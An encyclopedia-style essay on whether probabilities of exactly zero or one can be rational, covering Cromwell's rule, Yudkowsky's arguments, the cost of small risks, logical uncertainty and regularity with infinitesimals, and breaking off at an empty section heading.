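# Zero probabilities in decision-making: whether certainty can be rational, and what small risks are worth paying to avoid

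## What zero, one and expected value mean in a decision

Decision theory studies how people should choose when they cannot be sure what will happen. In its standard form, a person gives each possible outcome one number for how likely it is and another for how good or bad it is, then picks the option with the highest average value, weighted by likelihood. Philosophers and statisticians disagree about whether a rational person can ever give anything a probability of exactly zero or one, and about what follows if not.

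The disagreement matters because some harms are terrible. Nobody can prove that a given laboratory will never leak a deadly virus, so the probability of a leak seems to be above zero. Closing the laboratory would lower that probability a little, and closing every laboratory and every hospital that stores samples would lower it further. Even if no harm has a probability of exactly zero, it doesn't follow that we must give up everything we have to make a terrible harm slightly less likely. That conclusion requires a further premise about how bad the harm is, which is much more contentious than the claim about zero.

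### Credence and evidence

A credence is a person's degree of confidence in a statement, written as a number from 0 to 1. Someone who is 80 per cent confident of rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. Lindley (2000), in *The Philosophy of Statistics*, suggests finding the number by comparison with an urn of N balls, R of them red. If you think an event is exactly as uncertain as drawing a red ball at random from the urn, your credence in the event is R/N. A credence of one in a million corresponds to an urn of a million balls with one red, and a credence of zero corresponds to an urn with no red balls.

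Most Bayesians hold that credences, or degrees of belief, should obey the ordinary rules of probability: none is negative, and across a complete list of rival possibilities they add up to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the best-known argument for this, which uses bets. Suppose a person has a credence of 0.75 in a statement and 0.30 in its negation. She will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the statement is true, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. If she buys both, she spends $105 and collects $100 whether the statement is true or false.

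Credences should also respond to evidence. Conditionalization is the rule that after learning E, your new credence in a hypothesis H is your old credence in H given E:

new Cr(H) = Cr(H | E) = Cr(H and E) / Cr(E), provided Cr(E) is not zero.

In practice you drop every possibility that E rules out to zero, then scale up the survivors by a common factor until they add up to 1 again. Bayes' theorem rewrites the same quantity in a form that is easier to use, because people often know how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true:

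Cr(H | E) = Cr(E | H) × Cr(H) / Cr(E).

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality, gives an example in *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities*. Someone rolls a die. A bell has a 20 per cent chance of ringing if the die shows a 1, and a 10 per cent chance if it shows any other face. Before you hear anything, your credence in a 1 is 1/6, and your credence that the bell will ring is 1/6 × 0.2 + 5/6 × 0.1, or about 0.117. If you then hear the bell, your credence in a 1 becomes, by Bayes' theorem, 0.2 × 1/6 divided by 0.117, which is 2/7, or about 29 per cent.

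### Why zero and one never move

Suppose your credence in H is zero. "H and E" cannot be more probable than H, so its credence is also zero, and conditionalization gives 0 / Cr(E) = 0 for any E with nonzero credence. A credence of 1 in H cannot change either, because the negation of H has credence zero and stays there. If you meet evidence to which you had given a credence of zero, the formula requires dividing by zero and gives no answer.

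Lindley liked to illustrate this with the idea that the moon is made of green cheese, to which he would give perhaps one chance in a million. Suppose astronauts bring back samples that look and taste like cheese, and each sample independently is a thousand times more likely if the moon is cheese than if it is rock. The first sample raises the odds from about one in a million to about one in a thousand, the second makes them roughly even, and the third raises them to about a thousand to one in favour. A person who started with a probability of zero would stay at zero however many samples came back.

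Lindley therefore advised against assigning probabilities of exactly zero or one. In *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics* (1980) he called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 urged the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken. Lindley offered it as an addition to the rules of probability, which by themselves allow zeros. He gave the example of a scientist who is certain that a long string of ones and zeros behaves like tosses of a fair coin. After a hundred zeros in a row, the scientist still puts the probability of a one at 1/2, which breaks no rule of probability but shows that the scientist has learned nothing from the data. If the scientist leaves some probability for a biased coin, the estimate will follow the observed frequency. But if the string alternates, 0, 1, 0, 1, the scientist will again say 1/2, having given zero probability to the possibility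 that each digit depends on the one before. Lindley's solution was to work with a simple model, give it a probability near one, and be ready to drop it when the data look strange.

Lindley exempted logic and calculation from Cromwell's rule. He wrote that the rule does not apply to the millionth digit of pi, for example, because a long and accurate computation can establish it. In his later wording, A has probability 1 given B only if A is a logical consequence of B. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* notes that some people want to deny certainty about logical facts too.

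Yudkowsky argues that 0 and 1 should not count as probabilities. He expresses probabilities in decibels, calculated as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the odds. A probability of 0.9999 is about 40 decibels and 0.99999 is about 50, so moving from the first to the second takes evidence that is ten times as likely if the statement is true as if it is false. Probability 1 is infinite on this scale, so no finite amount of evidence can get there from a finite starting point. That is correct, but a change of scale cannot show that nobody may start out certain. Yudkowsky also concedes that someone would have to derive the standard theorems again without 0 and 1, since they assume that the probabilities of all the possibilities add up to exactly 1.

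Credences of 0 and 1 are fixed only if you update by conditionalization, and people change their minds in other ways. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bill is certain at dinner that he is eating spaghetti, but a year later he has no idea what he ate. His credence has fallen from 1, which conditionalization does not allow. Conditionalization also creates certainties, which is more awkward for Cromwell's rule. When you learn E, you give E a credence of 1 and its negation a credence of 0. Lindley's later wording of the rule permits this, because E follows logically from E, but conditionalization then gives you no way to doubt E later, for example because you may have misread a dial.

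The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a less strict rule for such cases. Experience may raise your credence in E to a value below 1, and you then keep your credences given E and given not-E the same. In Jeffrey's example, a gambler looks at a dark sky and becomes more confident that a racecourse will be muddy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the gambler thinks a horse has a 0.6 chance of winning on mud and 0.1 on dry ground, and that seeing the sky raises the gambler's credence in mud from 0.5 to 0.8. The credence in a win then rises from 0.35 to 0.50 without the gambler becoming certain of anything.

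### The price of a small risk

Cromwell's rule is advice about staying able to learn. Deciding how much to give up for safety is a separate question that involves expected utility. An option's expected utility is the sum of each possible outcome's probability times its utility, a number for how much the person prefers that outcome.

EU(act) = Σ P(outcome, given the act) × U(outcome)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the example of a walk with a 0.6 chance of rain. Taking an umbrella has a utility of 5 whether or not it rains, because the walker stays dry but has to carry it. Leaving it at home has a utility of 0 if the walker gets wet and 10 if the walker stays dry, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. A person who maximizes expected utility therefore takes the umbrella.

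Willingness to pay is the most that a person or society would give up to obtain a stated reduction in risk. If a device removes a one-in-a-million chance of losing $10 million, it prevents an expected loss of $10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = $10. Someone neutral about money risks, to whom every dollar matters equally, would pay up to $10 for it. For that person, the value depends on the size of the reduction, so going from three chances in a million to two is also worth $10, even though some risk remains.

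| Chance of losing $10 million | Most a risk-neutral person would pay to remove it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $100,000 |
| 1 in a million | $10 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 cent |
| 1 in a trillion | a thousandth of a cent |

Every chance in the table is above zero. Dividing the probability by a thousand also divides the price by a thousand, so for any sum, however small, there is a probability above zero at which the device is not worth that much. Knowing only that the probability is above zero is therefore not enough to set any price, let alone a large one, without the actual probability and the size of the loss.

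Few people are risk-neutral about losing $10 million. Daniel Bernoulli pointed out in 1738 that a rich man may sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance at 20,000, while a pauper would be foolish to, because an extra ducat means less to a person who already has many. The same effect makes protection against ruin worth more than the expected loss. Suppose someone has $11 million and their utility is the logarithm of their wealth, a common way to model Bernoulli's point. They would pay about $26 to avoid the same one-in-a-million chance of losing $10 million, and about 2.6 cents if the chance were one in a billion. Both amounts are about 2.6 times the expected loss, so the payment still shrinks almost exactly in proportion to the probability.

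### Three things people call zero

People arguing about tiny risks often switch between different meanings of "zero". In the most literal sense, a person who gives something zero probability is certain that it is false, as with drawing a red ball from an urn that contains none. No evidence can shift a credence of zero by conditionalization, and under Cromwell's rule people should avoid such credences except in matters of logic.

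Mathematicians also give probability zero to events that can happen. *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities* uses the example of a dart that will land in one of infinitely many positions, all equally probable. If each position had a probability of one in a thousand, then 1,001 of them would add up to more than 1, and any other positive number fails in the same way. On the standard theory, each position therefore has probability zero, even though the dart will land in one of them. Defenders of regularity, the proposed norm that every possible event gets a probability above zero, object to this. Lindley's rule is weaker than regularity. He banned zeros only for quantities with finitely many possible values, and for a continuous quantity he required only that no region of values get probability zero. A dart-thrower who gives zero to each exact point but a positive probability to every patch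 of the board can still learn where the darts tend to land.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), reports that some theorists would have people treat very small probabilities as zero when they choose, however much is at stake. A person who does this need not be certain that the unlikely event won't happen. Suppose she puts a danger at one in a billion and leaves it out of her plans, then finds evidence a million times likelier if the danger is real than if it is not. Her credence rises to about one in a thousand, and she may well start to plan for the danger. Had her credence been zero, the same evidence would not have changed it. So a person can follow Cromwell's rule and still spend nothing to reduce many risks, though whether ignoring them is defensible is another question.

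### What the demand to give up everything needs

Let G be the utility of everything you could give up, D how bad the disaster is, and p the amount by which your sacrifice would reduce its probability. Giving up everything is worth it only if D is greater than G / p. If p is one in a million, the disaster has to be more than a million times as bad as losing everything you have. Some disasters might be that bad. But Cromwell's rule implies only that the disaster's probability is above zero. It sets no minimum for p and gives no information about D. No finite D is large enough to justify giving up everything for every p above zero, because G / p grows without limit as p approaches zero.

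If an outcome is infinitely bad, any reduction in its probability is worth any finite loss, because even a millionth of infinity is infinite. This cannot arise in ordinary expected utility theory, where utilities are real numbers, which are all finite. Anyone who wants to allow infinitely bad outcomes has to give up continuity, the axiom that a small enough chance of the worst outcome never outweighs a gain.

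Lexical priority has the same effect without using infinity. It ranks one harm above all other considerations, so that no amount of anything else can outweigh it. A person who ranks nuclear war this way compares options by the chance of nuclear war and considers everything else only to break ties, as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when the first letters match. Even a one-in-a-trillion reduction in the chance of war then outweighs every other benefit. Lexical priority also violates continuity.

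The remaining route keeps every stake finite but sets no limit on how large stakes can be. *Tiny probabilities of great value* illustrates this with charities. One saves a single life for certain. Another has a 1 per cent chance of saving 1,000 people, which is 10 lives in expectation, so a person who maximizes expected lives saved prefers it. The same reasoning favours a charity with a probability of 10⁻²⁶ of saving 10²⁷ lives, also 10 in expectation, although choosing it means letting someone die for a chance that will almost certainly come to nothing. However small the probability gets, a large enough stake makes up for it. This premise is weaker than an infinite stake or a lexical ranking, since the amount worth paying to avoid any particular disaster is still finite and shrinks with its probability. To justify the same payment as the probability falls, someone has to keep naming bigger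 disasters, and give a reason to think that each is not less likely by at least the same factor as it is bigger.

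## Whether 53 is prime: certainty about arithmetic

Lindley let people be certain about logic and calculation, but Yudkowsky argues in essays from 2007 and 2008 that nobody should give even 2 + 2 = 4 a probability of exactly 1. He guesses in *Infinite Certainty* (2008) that the sum is always and precisely true, but he thinks nobody can completely rule out having hallucinated or misremembered all the occasions on which two things and two more made four.

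### Ten thousand equally secure statements

Yudkowsky uses calibration to judge how much confidence short of 100 per cent is justified. A person is well calibrated if the statements she gives a probability of 99 per cent are true 99 times in 100, and likewise at every other level. He says that someone who is 99.99 per cent confident that 2 + 2 = 4 is therefore claiming she could make 10,000 independent statements, each as secure as that one, and be wrong about once. He thinks this might be possible for 2 + 2 = 4, which is extremely simple and which everybody takes for granted, but not for "53 is a prime number". He expects that anyone who tried to compile 10,000 statements of that sort, with a new method each time and not just a long list of primes, would be wrong more than once.

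The table shows what higher levels of confidence would involve, at Yudkowsky's imagined pace of one statement every 20 seconds for 16 hours a day. The decibels are the log-odds units from the previous section.

| Confidence | Decibels | Statements per error | Time needed to make them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 20 | 100 | 33 minutes |
| 99.99% | 40 | 10,000 | 3.5 days |
| 99.9999% | 60 | 1 million | about a year |
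| 99.9999999999% | 120 | 1 trillion | about 950,000 years |

Yudkowsky gives the time for the last row as a hundred human lifetimes, but at this pace it would take about ten thousand, so his essay seems to contain an arithmetic error.

Yudkowsky also mentions a story about a friend of Peter de Blanc's. De Blanc (2008), in a blog post also called *Infinite Certainty*, published their online chat from late on 28 July 2006. De Blanc asked how likely it was that 81,241 is prime. The friend answered "very" but was too tired to put a number on it. (In fact 81,241 is 137 × 593.) De Blanc then asked about 7. The friend gave it probability 1 and agreed to pay $100 if 7 ever turned out not to be prime. The friend took the same bet on 11, 13, 17, 19 and 23, refused 27, and answered correctly through the thirties and forties, turning down 33, 39 and 49. The friend, who had been awake for 24 hours, then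 accepted the bet on 51, which is 3 × 17, and so lost one of the thirteen bets accepted.

One of Yudkowsky's readers replied by proving that 53 is prime. If a number is not prime, it has a prime factor no greater than its square root. The square root of 53 is less than 8, so the only candidates are 2, 3, 5 and 7. 53 is odd and does not end in 0 or 5. The nearest multiples of 3 are 51 and 54, and those of 7 are 49 and 56. So 53 is prime, and the reader claimed to be at least 99.99 per cent confident of it.

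That claim is hard to fault. De Blanc's friend lost the money by not checking. The second of the same four divisions would have shown that 51 is divisible by 3.

### Which statements count as equally secure

If a well-calibrated person gives 99.99 per cent to each of 10,000 statements, then on average one of them is false. It doesn't follow that someone who is entitled to 99.99 per cent for one statement can produce 9,999 more that are equally certain. The task is long and boring, and people get careless. The reader who proved that 53 is prime tried to type out a list of certain statements and soon wrote 1 + 0 = 10, meaning 1 + 9 = 10. By that point the statements are less secure than the first one, so mistakes among them are poor evidence about it.

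Yudkowsky's test therefore depends on which statements we group together. "53 is prime" is a claim that a number below 100 is prime, and de Blanc's tired friend accepted thirteen of those and got one wrong. It is also a claim that someone has proved by checking every possible factor, and such claims are surely wrong much less often. The second group seems the better guide for someone who has done the checking. But few people have done enough careful proofs to know how often they make mistakes in them, so the probability they choose will be partly a guess.

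The demand for independent statements also causes trouble. Suppose there is one chance in 10,000 that you have badly misunderstood what a prime is and your whole list of 10,000 primes is wrong, and that otherwise the whole list is right. The average number of errors is still one, but 9,999 times out of 10,000 you would see none at all. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which reasonable probabilities produce a terrible record. Statements come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Every statement in a block is true if a certain very remote digit of pi is even, and false if it is odd. A person who cannot work out the digits should give each statement a probability of 50 per cent. Yet partway through a huge block of true statements, her calibration record will be awful, because nearly all the statements she gave 50 per cent will have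 been true.

Combining checks is another way to get past 99.99 per cent. Suppose a check always passes a prime number and wrongly passes one in a hundred numbers that are not prime. A pass is then a hundred times as likely if the number is prime, which is 20 decibels of evidence. Starting from even odds, two independent passes take you to 40 decibels, or 99.99 per cent, and three take you to 60. But it is hard to keep the checks independent. If you repeat a calculation while tired, you may well repeat the mistake. A calculator or a second person helps, but you still have to read the answer correctly and remember it. So extra checks add less and less, and none of them takes you to infinite decibels. The same is true of scientific arguments, such as the one physicists gave that the Large Hadron Collider was safe.

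People can also be too modest. Some who learn that they should never be 100 per cent certain start saying 99 per cent instead. That is 40 decibels short of 99.9999 per cent, and the gap matters a great deal when people judge dangers. A person who ran a 0.1 per cent risk of death every day would live less than three years on average, so someone who wrongly believed that going outdoors carried that risk might never leave the house.

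### Whether probability theory can do without 0 and 1

*0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities* makes a claim about mathematics as well as people: on the decibel scale of evidence, probability 1 lies at plus infinity and probability 0 at minus infinity. Going from 0.502 to 0.503 takes less than a fiftieth of a decibel, while the much smaller step from 0.9999 to 0.99999 takes 10 decibels.

Yudkowsky concludes that 0 and 1 are not probabilities, just as infinity is not an ordinary number. But he also treats odds, p / (1 − p), as a legitimate scale, and on that scale probability 1 is infinite while probability 0 is just 0. If being infinite on a scale disqualified a number from being a probability, the odds scale would rule out 1 but not 0. That makes no sense, because giving X a probability of 0 means giving its negation a probability of 1. The decibel scale is a good guide to how much evidence a change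 of mind requires, but it can't be used to determine which numbers are probabilities.

The standard axioms require a probability of 1 for the sure event, meaning that some possibility or other happens. Yudkowsky replies that a die might land on its edge or a meteor might hit it, so the chances of the six faces don't quite add up to 1. That's true, but "one of the six faces, or anything else" still gets a probability of 1. He allows that someone could keep the old theorems by adding a symbol for all the possibilities nobody has considered. He says he would prefer a theory without such a symbol, but doesn't offer one.

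Conditional probability raises a similar problem. The probability of X given X is P(X and X) / P(X), which equals 1 whenever P(X) is above zero. A defender of Yudkowsky can say that this is a ratio of two probabilities and need not be a probability. But if you update by conditionalization, your credence in X becomes 1 when you learn X, so anyone who wants to avoid certainty about evidence needs something like Jeffrey's rule.

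So "0 and 1 are not probabilities" looks false, at least until somebody builds a replacement for the standard theory. "No real thinker should be certain of anything" is a weaker claim that does not depend on the first, and it is advice for people who make mistakes. Yudkowsky quotes a version of it from Rafal Smigrodski, who wrote, "I am not totally sure I have to be always unsure." Smigrodski allowed that he might be legitimately sure of something, but he disliked the idea of never being able to change his mind. The advice does not refute itself, since a person can be very confident of it without being certain.

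### The reasoner who knows every theorem

Anyone who accepts the weaker claim still has to explain how the probability axioms apply to people. The axioms require a person to be certain of every logical truth, however complicated, and at least as confident of whatever follows from a statement as of the statement itself. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate it with the 87,653rd digit of pi. Suppose the digit is a 7. Then "if 1 + 1 = 2, the digit is a 7" is mathematically true, so a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. She is also as sure that 53 is prime as she is of the axioms of arithmetic, and she never wonders whether 81,241 is prime.

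People do have to estimate whether a number is prime, and some estimates are better than others. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, notes that before trying any divisions, a reasonable probability that a large number N is prime is 1 divided by the natural logarithm of N. For 81,241 that is about 9 per cent, and it rises to about 33 per cent once you notice that 2, 3 and 5 do not divide it. So even without knowing the factors, De Blanc's friend was badly overconfident in saying "very". But the standard theory cannot accept 33 per cent as a sensible answer, because the only coherent answer is zero.

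Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, describes two arguments for omniscience. The first is the Dutch book argument, the argument from bets in the previous section, which says that credences that break the axioms lead to a guaranteed loss. The second says that if your credences break the axioms, some other set of credences is guaranteed to be more accurate. Pettigrew counters with the case of a student who has just learned to test formulas with truth tables and is testing Peirce's law, "((p → q) → p) → p". The law is true in all four rows of its table. Surely the student is not irrational to start out unsure and to become more confident as each row comes out true.

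In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking suggested a way around both arguments. They depend on the word "guaranteed", and a guarantee has to cover some set of possible worlds. If the set contains only worlds that obey logic, anyone who bets against a theorem is guaranteed to lose. Hacking proposed using the worlds that are possible for the person at the time, meaning the ones she has not yet ruled out by observation, reasoning or anything else. De Blanc's friend had not ruled out a world in which 51 is prime. Logically, the bet was certain to lose, but the friend could not see that, and on Hacking's view a loss you can't see does not make you incoherent.

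Ignorance of this kind can still deserve criticism, and Pettigrew works out when by using a theorem about the value of information from the statistician I. J. Good. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone offers you $1 in return for a promise to pay $100 if 51 is not prime, and your credence that it is prime is 99.5 per cent. Given your credence, accepting straight away is worth $1 − 0.005 × $100 = 50 cents on average. If you check first and accept only if 51 is prime, the offer is worth 0.995 × $1, or just under a dollar. The check is therefore worth about 50 cents to you, which is a lot for the effort of dividing 51 by 3. Checking would never be a waste for someone who could think without time or effort, and Pettigrew still requires ideal agents with no limits on computation or memory to be logically omniscient.

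Hacking's proposal explains doubt before a proof better than doubt after one. Once you have ruled out every world in which 53 isn't prime, the same Dutch book argument requires a credence of 1. Whether that is reasonable depends on what it takes to rule out a world. Pettigrew offers one account on which a reliable method of reasoning is enough, but a reliable method can still occasionally go wrong. Yudkowsky's worry about a faulty brain would then apply to someone who is certain by Hacking's rules.

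### Probabilities as market prices

Garrabrant and colleagues give a mathematical account of how a reasoner's confidence in unproved statements should change as she thinks. They treat each statement as a share worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probabilities are the prices at which she must buy or sell these shares. A separate process slowly proves theorems while traders look for mispriced shares.

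Suppose the market priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever. A trader could buy one share a day and, once the proof appeared, make 50 cents on each new share, with no limit on the total profit. Traders can also profit from statements that nobody will ever prove. Suppose there is a proof that A or B is true, but no proof of either. A trader who buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents spends $5, and the shares are worth at least $10 whichever is true. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that a market that paid out only on proofs would price whether a statement is provable, and a statement and its negation can both be unprovable. The method of Garrabrant and colleagues values shares in every world still consistent with the theorems proved so far, so it can give sensible probabilities even to unprovable statements.

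A reasoner counts as a logical inductor if no trader can make unlimited profits from her prices while risking only a limited amount. The rule covers only traders whose computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. This demands less than the standard Dutch book condition, which you fail if a bookie can exploit you just by knowing one theorem that you don't. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can meet the weaker condition. Roughly, the program combines the traders into one large trader and each day finds prices at which that trader neither buys nor sells.

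The resulting probabilities behave much as a good mathematician's might. The prices of provable statements approach $1 over time. If someone can quickly write down a series of true statements that are very slow to prove, the program learns to give them high probabilities long before they are proved. If distant digits of pi are hard to predict, it learns to give a probability of about 10 per cent to the claim that a given one is a 7.

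Garrabrant and colleagues also extend Cromwell's rule to mathematics, so that a reasoner should avoid probabilities of 0 and 1 for statements that nobody has proved or disproved. A logical inductor can break this rule for a while. If you set every price to zero on the 23rd day, the sequence of prices would still qualify as a logical inductor, because the test concerns unlimited profits over time. But the price of a statement that has no disproof cannot stay at zero. Suppose a trader with $1 buys one share when the price falls below 50 cents, another when it falls below 25 cents, and so on. If the price kept sinking towards zero, the trader would collect an unlimited number of shares for a dollar, and each might still be worth $1. So the price has to settle above zero. A price of zero can recover because trading moves it, whereas a credence of zero can never recover under conditionalization.

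Garrabrant and colleagues call the method impractical because it wastes computing power and may take extremely long to reach good probabilities. They also cite a proof by Will Sawin and Abram Demski that no computer program can approximate beliefs that meet three conditions at once: they are at least weakly consistent, they avoid certainty about unproved statements, and they approach certainty about every general claim as they take in all its instances.

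The theory also assumes that the process that proves theorems never makes mistakes. It describes a reasoner who hasn't had time to find out whether 53 is prime, but Yudkowsky was worried about one who has done the division and got it wrong.

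## A coin that lands heads forever: possible events with probability zero

Even a reasoner who never makes mistakes may have to give probability zero to something that could happen. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin forever. The chance that the first n tosses all land heads is 1/2ⁿ, which is 1 in 1,024 for ten tosses and about 1 in 10³⁰ for a hundred. Heads on every toss is less likely than any such finite run, so its probability must be smaller than 1/2ⁿ for every n. No real number above zero is that small, so in standard probability theory the endless run has probability zero. Yet it could happen, and it is as likely as any other endless sequence of heads and tails.

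Regularity, the norm that every possible event gets a probability above zero, rules out giving an endless run of heads probability zero. How strict the norm is depends on what "possible" means. Tang, in *Regularity Reformulated*, notes that Abner Shimony, John Kemeny and Rudolf Carnap had logical possibility in mind. That makes the norm very strict. Logic alone does not rule out that you don't exist, so the norm forbids you to be certain that you do, though surely you may be. Hájek, in *Staying Regular?*, adds the example "Clinton is the number 17", which logic alone does not rule out either. If "possible" instead means compatible with what you know, the norm becomes too lax. Someone who knows that no asteroid hit the Earth in 400 BCE could then be certain of it, even though her evidence leaves some room for doubt. Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, avoids both problems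 with a version on which a rational person gives credence zero only to what she is certain is false. The coin is a hard case for this version too, since nobody who understands the set-up is certain that the endless run won't happen.

### Open minds and bets that cannot win

One argument for regularity, which also motivates Cromwell's rule, is that conditionalization can never raise a credence of zero. The argument is strong for a hypothesis such as "this coin has two heads", which a long run of heads should make likely.

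The objection that assigning zero is stubborn is weaker for an endless run of heads from a fair coin. Easwaran asks whether anybody could learn something that makes the run likely. No finite number of heads will do it, because if you are sure the coin is fair, there are always infinitely many fair tosses left. You would have to learn something that itself had probability zero, such as that all the tosses came out the same way. If people can't learn such things, it is hardly stubborn to stay at zero. If they can, they need a way to update on events of probability zero. The philosopher Karl Popper supplied one by treating conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them as ratios. Someone who learns that all the tosses matched could then move to 1/2 for all heads and 1/2 for all tails, although she had given zero to both.

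Shimony and Kemeny gave the betting argument in 1955. Suppose your credence in the endless run is zero, and you hold a ticket that pays $1 if the run happens. The ticket's expected value is $0, so you should be willing to give it away. But then you might lose a dollar and cannot gain anything. Shimony and Kemeny wanted rational credences to be strictly coherent, meaning that they never lead you to accept bets that can lose and cannot win. Ordinary coherence only rules out bets that are certain to lose.

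Pettigrew examines this reasoning in *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity* (2018). He calls it an "almost-Dutch Book" argument because the loss is possible but not guaranteed. It relies on the premise that if your credence in a statement is p, you may pay p × S for a bet that returns S if the statement is true, where S is negative if you are selling. Giving away the ticket is then permissible, although refusing would leave you at least as well off in every case and better off in one.

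Pettigrew also found that the usual version of the argument does not cover some people. Suppose you give 0.5 to "it will rain tomorrow" and 0.5 to "it will rain and be hot", and have no credence, not even zero, in "it will rain and not be hot". You haven't assigned zero to anything, yet your credences imply that a cool, wet day has probability zero. You will sell a £10 bet on rain for £5 and buy a £10 bet on hot rain for £5. On a hot, wet day the payments cancel, and on a dry day neither bet pays out. On a cool, wet day you lose £10. Pettigrew sketches a proof that someone can construct bets like these against anyone whose credences cannot be extended to regular ones.

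The mathematics works, but the premise about prices is doubtful. Easwaran accepts that you should buy below your expected value and sell above it, but denies that you must be willing to trade at exactly that value. The ordinary Dutch book argument still works after this change. The woman who paid $75 and $30 for two tickets that together always return $100 would still be certain to lose if each ticket were a dollar cheaper. The argument for regularity fails, however, because the seller can gain something at any price above zero. If she sells the ticket for a cent, she will gain a cent unless the run happens. At a price of exactly zero, she can refuse without having a positive credence in the run, because she sees that she might lose and can't win.

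### Why real numbers run out

The problem arises whether or not the coin is fair. If mutually exclusive outcomes have real-number probabilities, then for any positive whole number n, at most n of them can have a probability of 1/n or more, because the probabilities of n + 1 such outcomes would add up to more than 1. So at most one outcome has probability 1, at most two have 1/2 or more, and so on. Every outcome with a positive probability belongs to at least one of these groups, since any positive real number is larger than 1/n for some n. Each group is finite, so you can put all the outcomes with positive probability into a single list by going through the groups in order.

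No list contains all the endless sequences of heads and tails. Given any list, you can build a sequence that differs from every one on it by taking the opposite of the first toss in the first sequence, the opposite of the second toss in the second sequence, and so on. Mathematicians call a collection like this uncountable. If you assign real-valued probabilities to an uncountable collection of exclusive outcomes, all but a countable number of them must get zero. The outcomes on an infinite list can all have positive probabilities, since 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 1.

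Nobody will ever toss a coin forever. Easwaran offers a more realistic case, the exact value of a physical constant, which measurements can narrow to a range but not to a point. Pruss (2021), in *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems*, argues that endless tosses and perfectly continuous spinners do not come up in scientific practice. For the cases that do, he thinks scientists can keep using ordinary probabilities and choose ones that are regular enough. A physicist might give probability 1/2 to the hypothesis that an exponent is exactly 2 and spread the rest over the nearby values. That seems like good advice for physicists, but it leaves most exact values with probability zero, so it doesn't preserve regularity as a rule for every possible event.

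### Infinitely small probabilities

In 1980 the philosophers David Lewis and Brian Skyrms proposed keeping regularity and dropping the requirement that probabilities be real numbers. The mathematician Abraham Robinson had shown in the 1960s how to extend the real numbers to include infinitesimals. An infinitesimal is greater than zero but smaller than 1/n for every positive whole number n. The resulting hyperreal numbers follow the usual rules of arithmetic. If ε is an infinitesimal, then ε/2 is a smaller one, 2ε is a larger one, and 1/ε is infinite.

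We can prove that such a system exists by taking all the true sentences about real numbers (in a suitable formal language) and adding the sentences c > 0, c < 1, c < 1/2, c < 1/3 and so on. Any finite selection of these sentences is true if c is a small enough positive real number. By the compactness theorem, a standard theorem of logic, if every finite selection from a set of sentences can be true together, then all of them can. So some number system contains such a c.

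Allen Bernstein and Frank Wattenberg used hyperreals in 1969 to give every point where a fair dart might land a probability above zero. However, an infinite list of infinitesimals generally has no well-defined sum. A defender of regularity who uses hyperreals therefore has to give up the axiom that lets you add the probabilities of infinitely many exclusive outcomes, and can add only finitely many.

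Easwaran points out that infinitesimals do little for open-mindedness. If A has an infinitesimal probability and B has an ordinary positive one, then P(A | B) is at most P(A) / P(B), which is still infinitesimal. If someone who is sure a coin is fair watches it land heads a billion times, her credence that it will land heads forever grows by an enormous but finite factor, and it remains smaller than any positive real number. Only evidence that itself had a zero or infinitesimal probability could make the endless run likely, and opponents of regularity were already in that position.

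### Williamson's two coins

Williamson's *How probable is an infinite sequence of heads?* (2007) argues that an endless run of heads must have probability zero even if probabilities can be infinitesimal. Easwaran presents the argument with two fair coins. Someone tosses each coin once a second forever, starting at second 1 for the first coin and one second later for the other.

1. The first coin lands heads forever only if it lands heads at second 1 and at every second after that. The first toss is independent of the rest and has a 1/2 chance of heads. So the full run is half as likely as the same coin's run from second 2.
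2. From second 2 onwards, both coins are fair and their tosses happen at the same moments. So the first coin's run from second 2 is exactly as likely as the second coin's full run.
3. Each coin's full run consists of heads once a second forever, and the second coin merely starts a second later. So the two full runs are equally likely.
4. Let x be the probability of the first coin's full run. By step 1, its run from second 2 has probability 2x. By steps 2 and 3, 2x = x, so x is zero.

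An infinitesimal cannot save regularity here, because 2ε is larger than ε. Defenders have to reject step 2 or step 3. Ruth Weintraub rejects step 3 and accepts that the second coin's run is more likely than the first coin's. Howson (2019), in *A better way of framing Williamson's coin-tossing argument*, denies that the two events have the same structure. If you represent events as sets of sequences for a single coin, "heads from the first toss on" contains one sequence, while "heads from the second toss on" contains two, since the first toss can go either way. Howson thinks a version of the argument that does not assume the events have the same structure fails too. Parker, in *Symmetry Arguments Against Regular Probability*, replies that Howson is describing the sets that represent the events in a mathematical model, whereas Williamson was describing the tosses themselves.

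Williamson's argument assumes not only the rules of probability but also that a run's probability cannot depend on when the tossing starts. This second assumption is very plausible if probabilities come from physical laws that stay the same over time. Someone who cares more about regularity than about this symmetry can still reject the assumption without contradiction.

Someone who gives an endless run of heads an infinitesimal probability would want to know which infinitesimal to use. Suppose the tossing continued up to some infinite number N in the hyperreal system. Heads on every toss up to N would seem to have probability 1/2ᴺ. That outcome includes heads on every ordinary toss, so the endless run must be at least as likely. But for any infinitesimal, there is an infinite N for which 1/2ᴺ is larger. The run's probability would then be greater than every infinitesimal and less than every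 positive real number, and no number in the system meets both conditions. Easwaran traces the mistake to the set of ordinary whole numbers, which cannot be defined inside the hyperreal system, so a calculation within that system can't be about the ordinary tosses alone.

### Parker's dartboard

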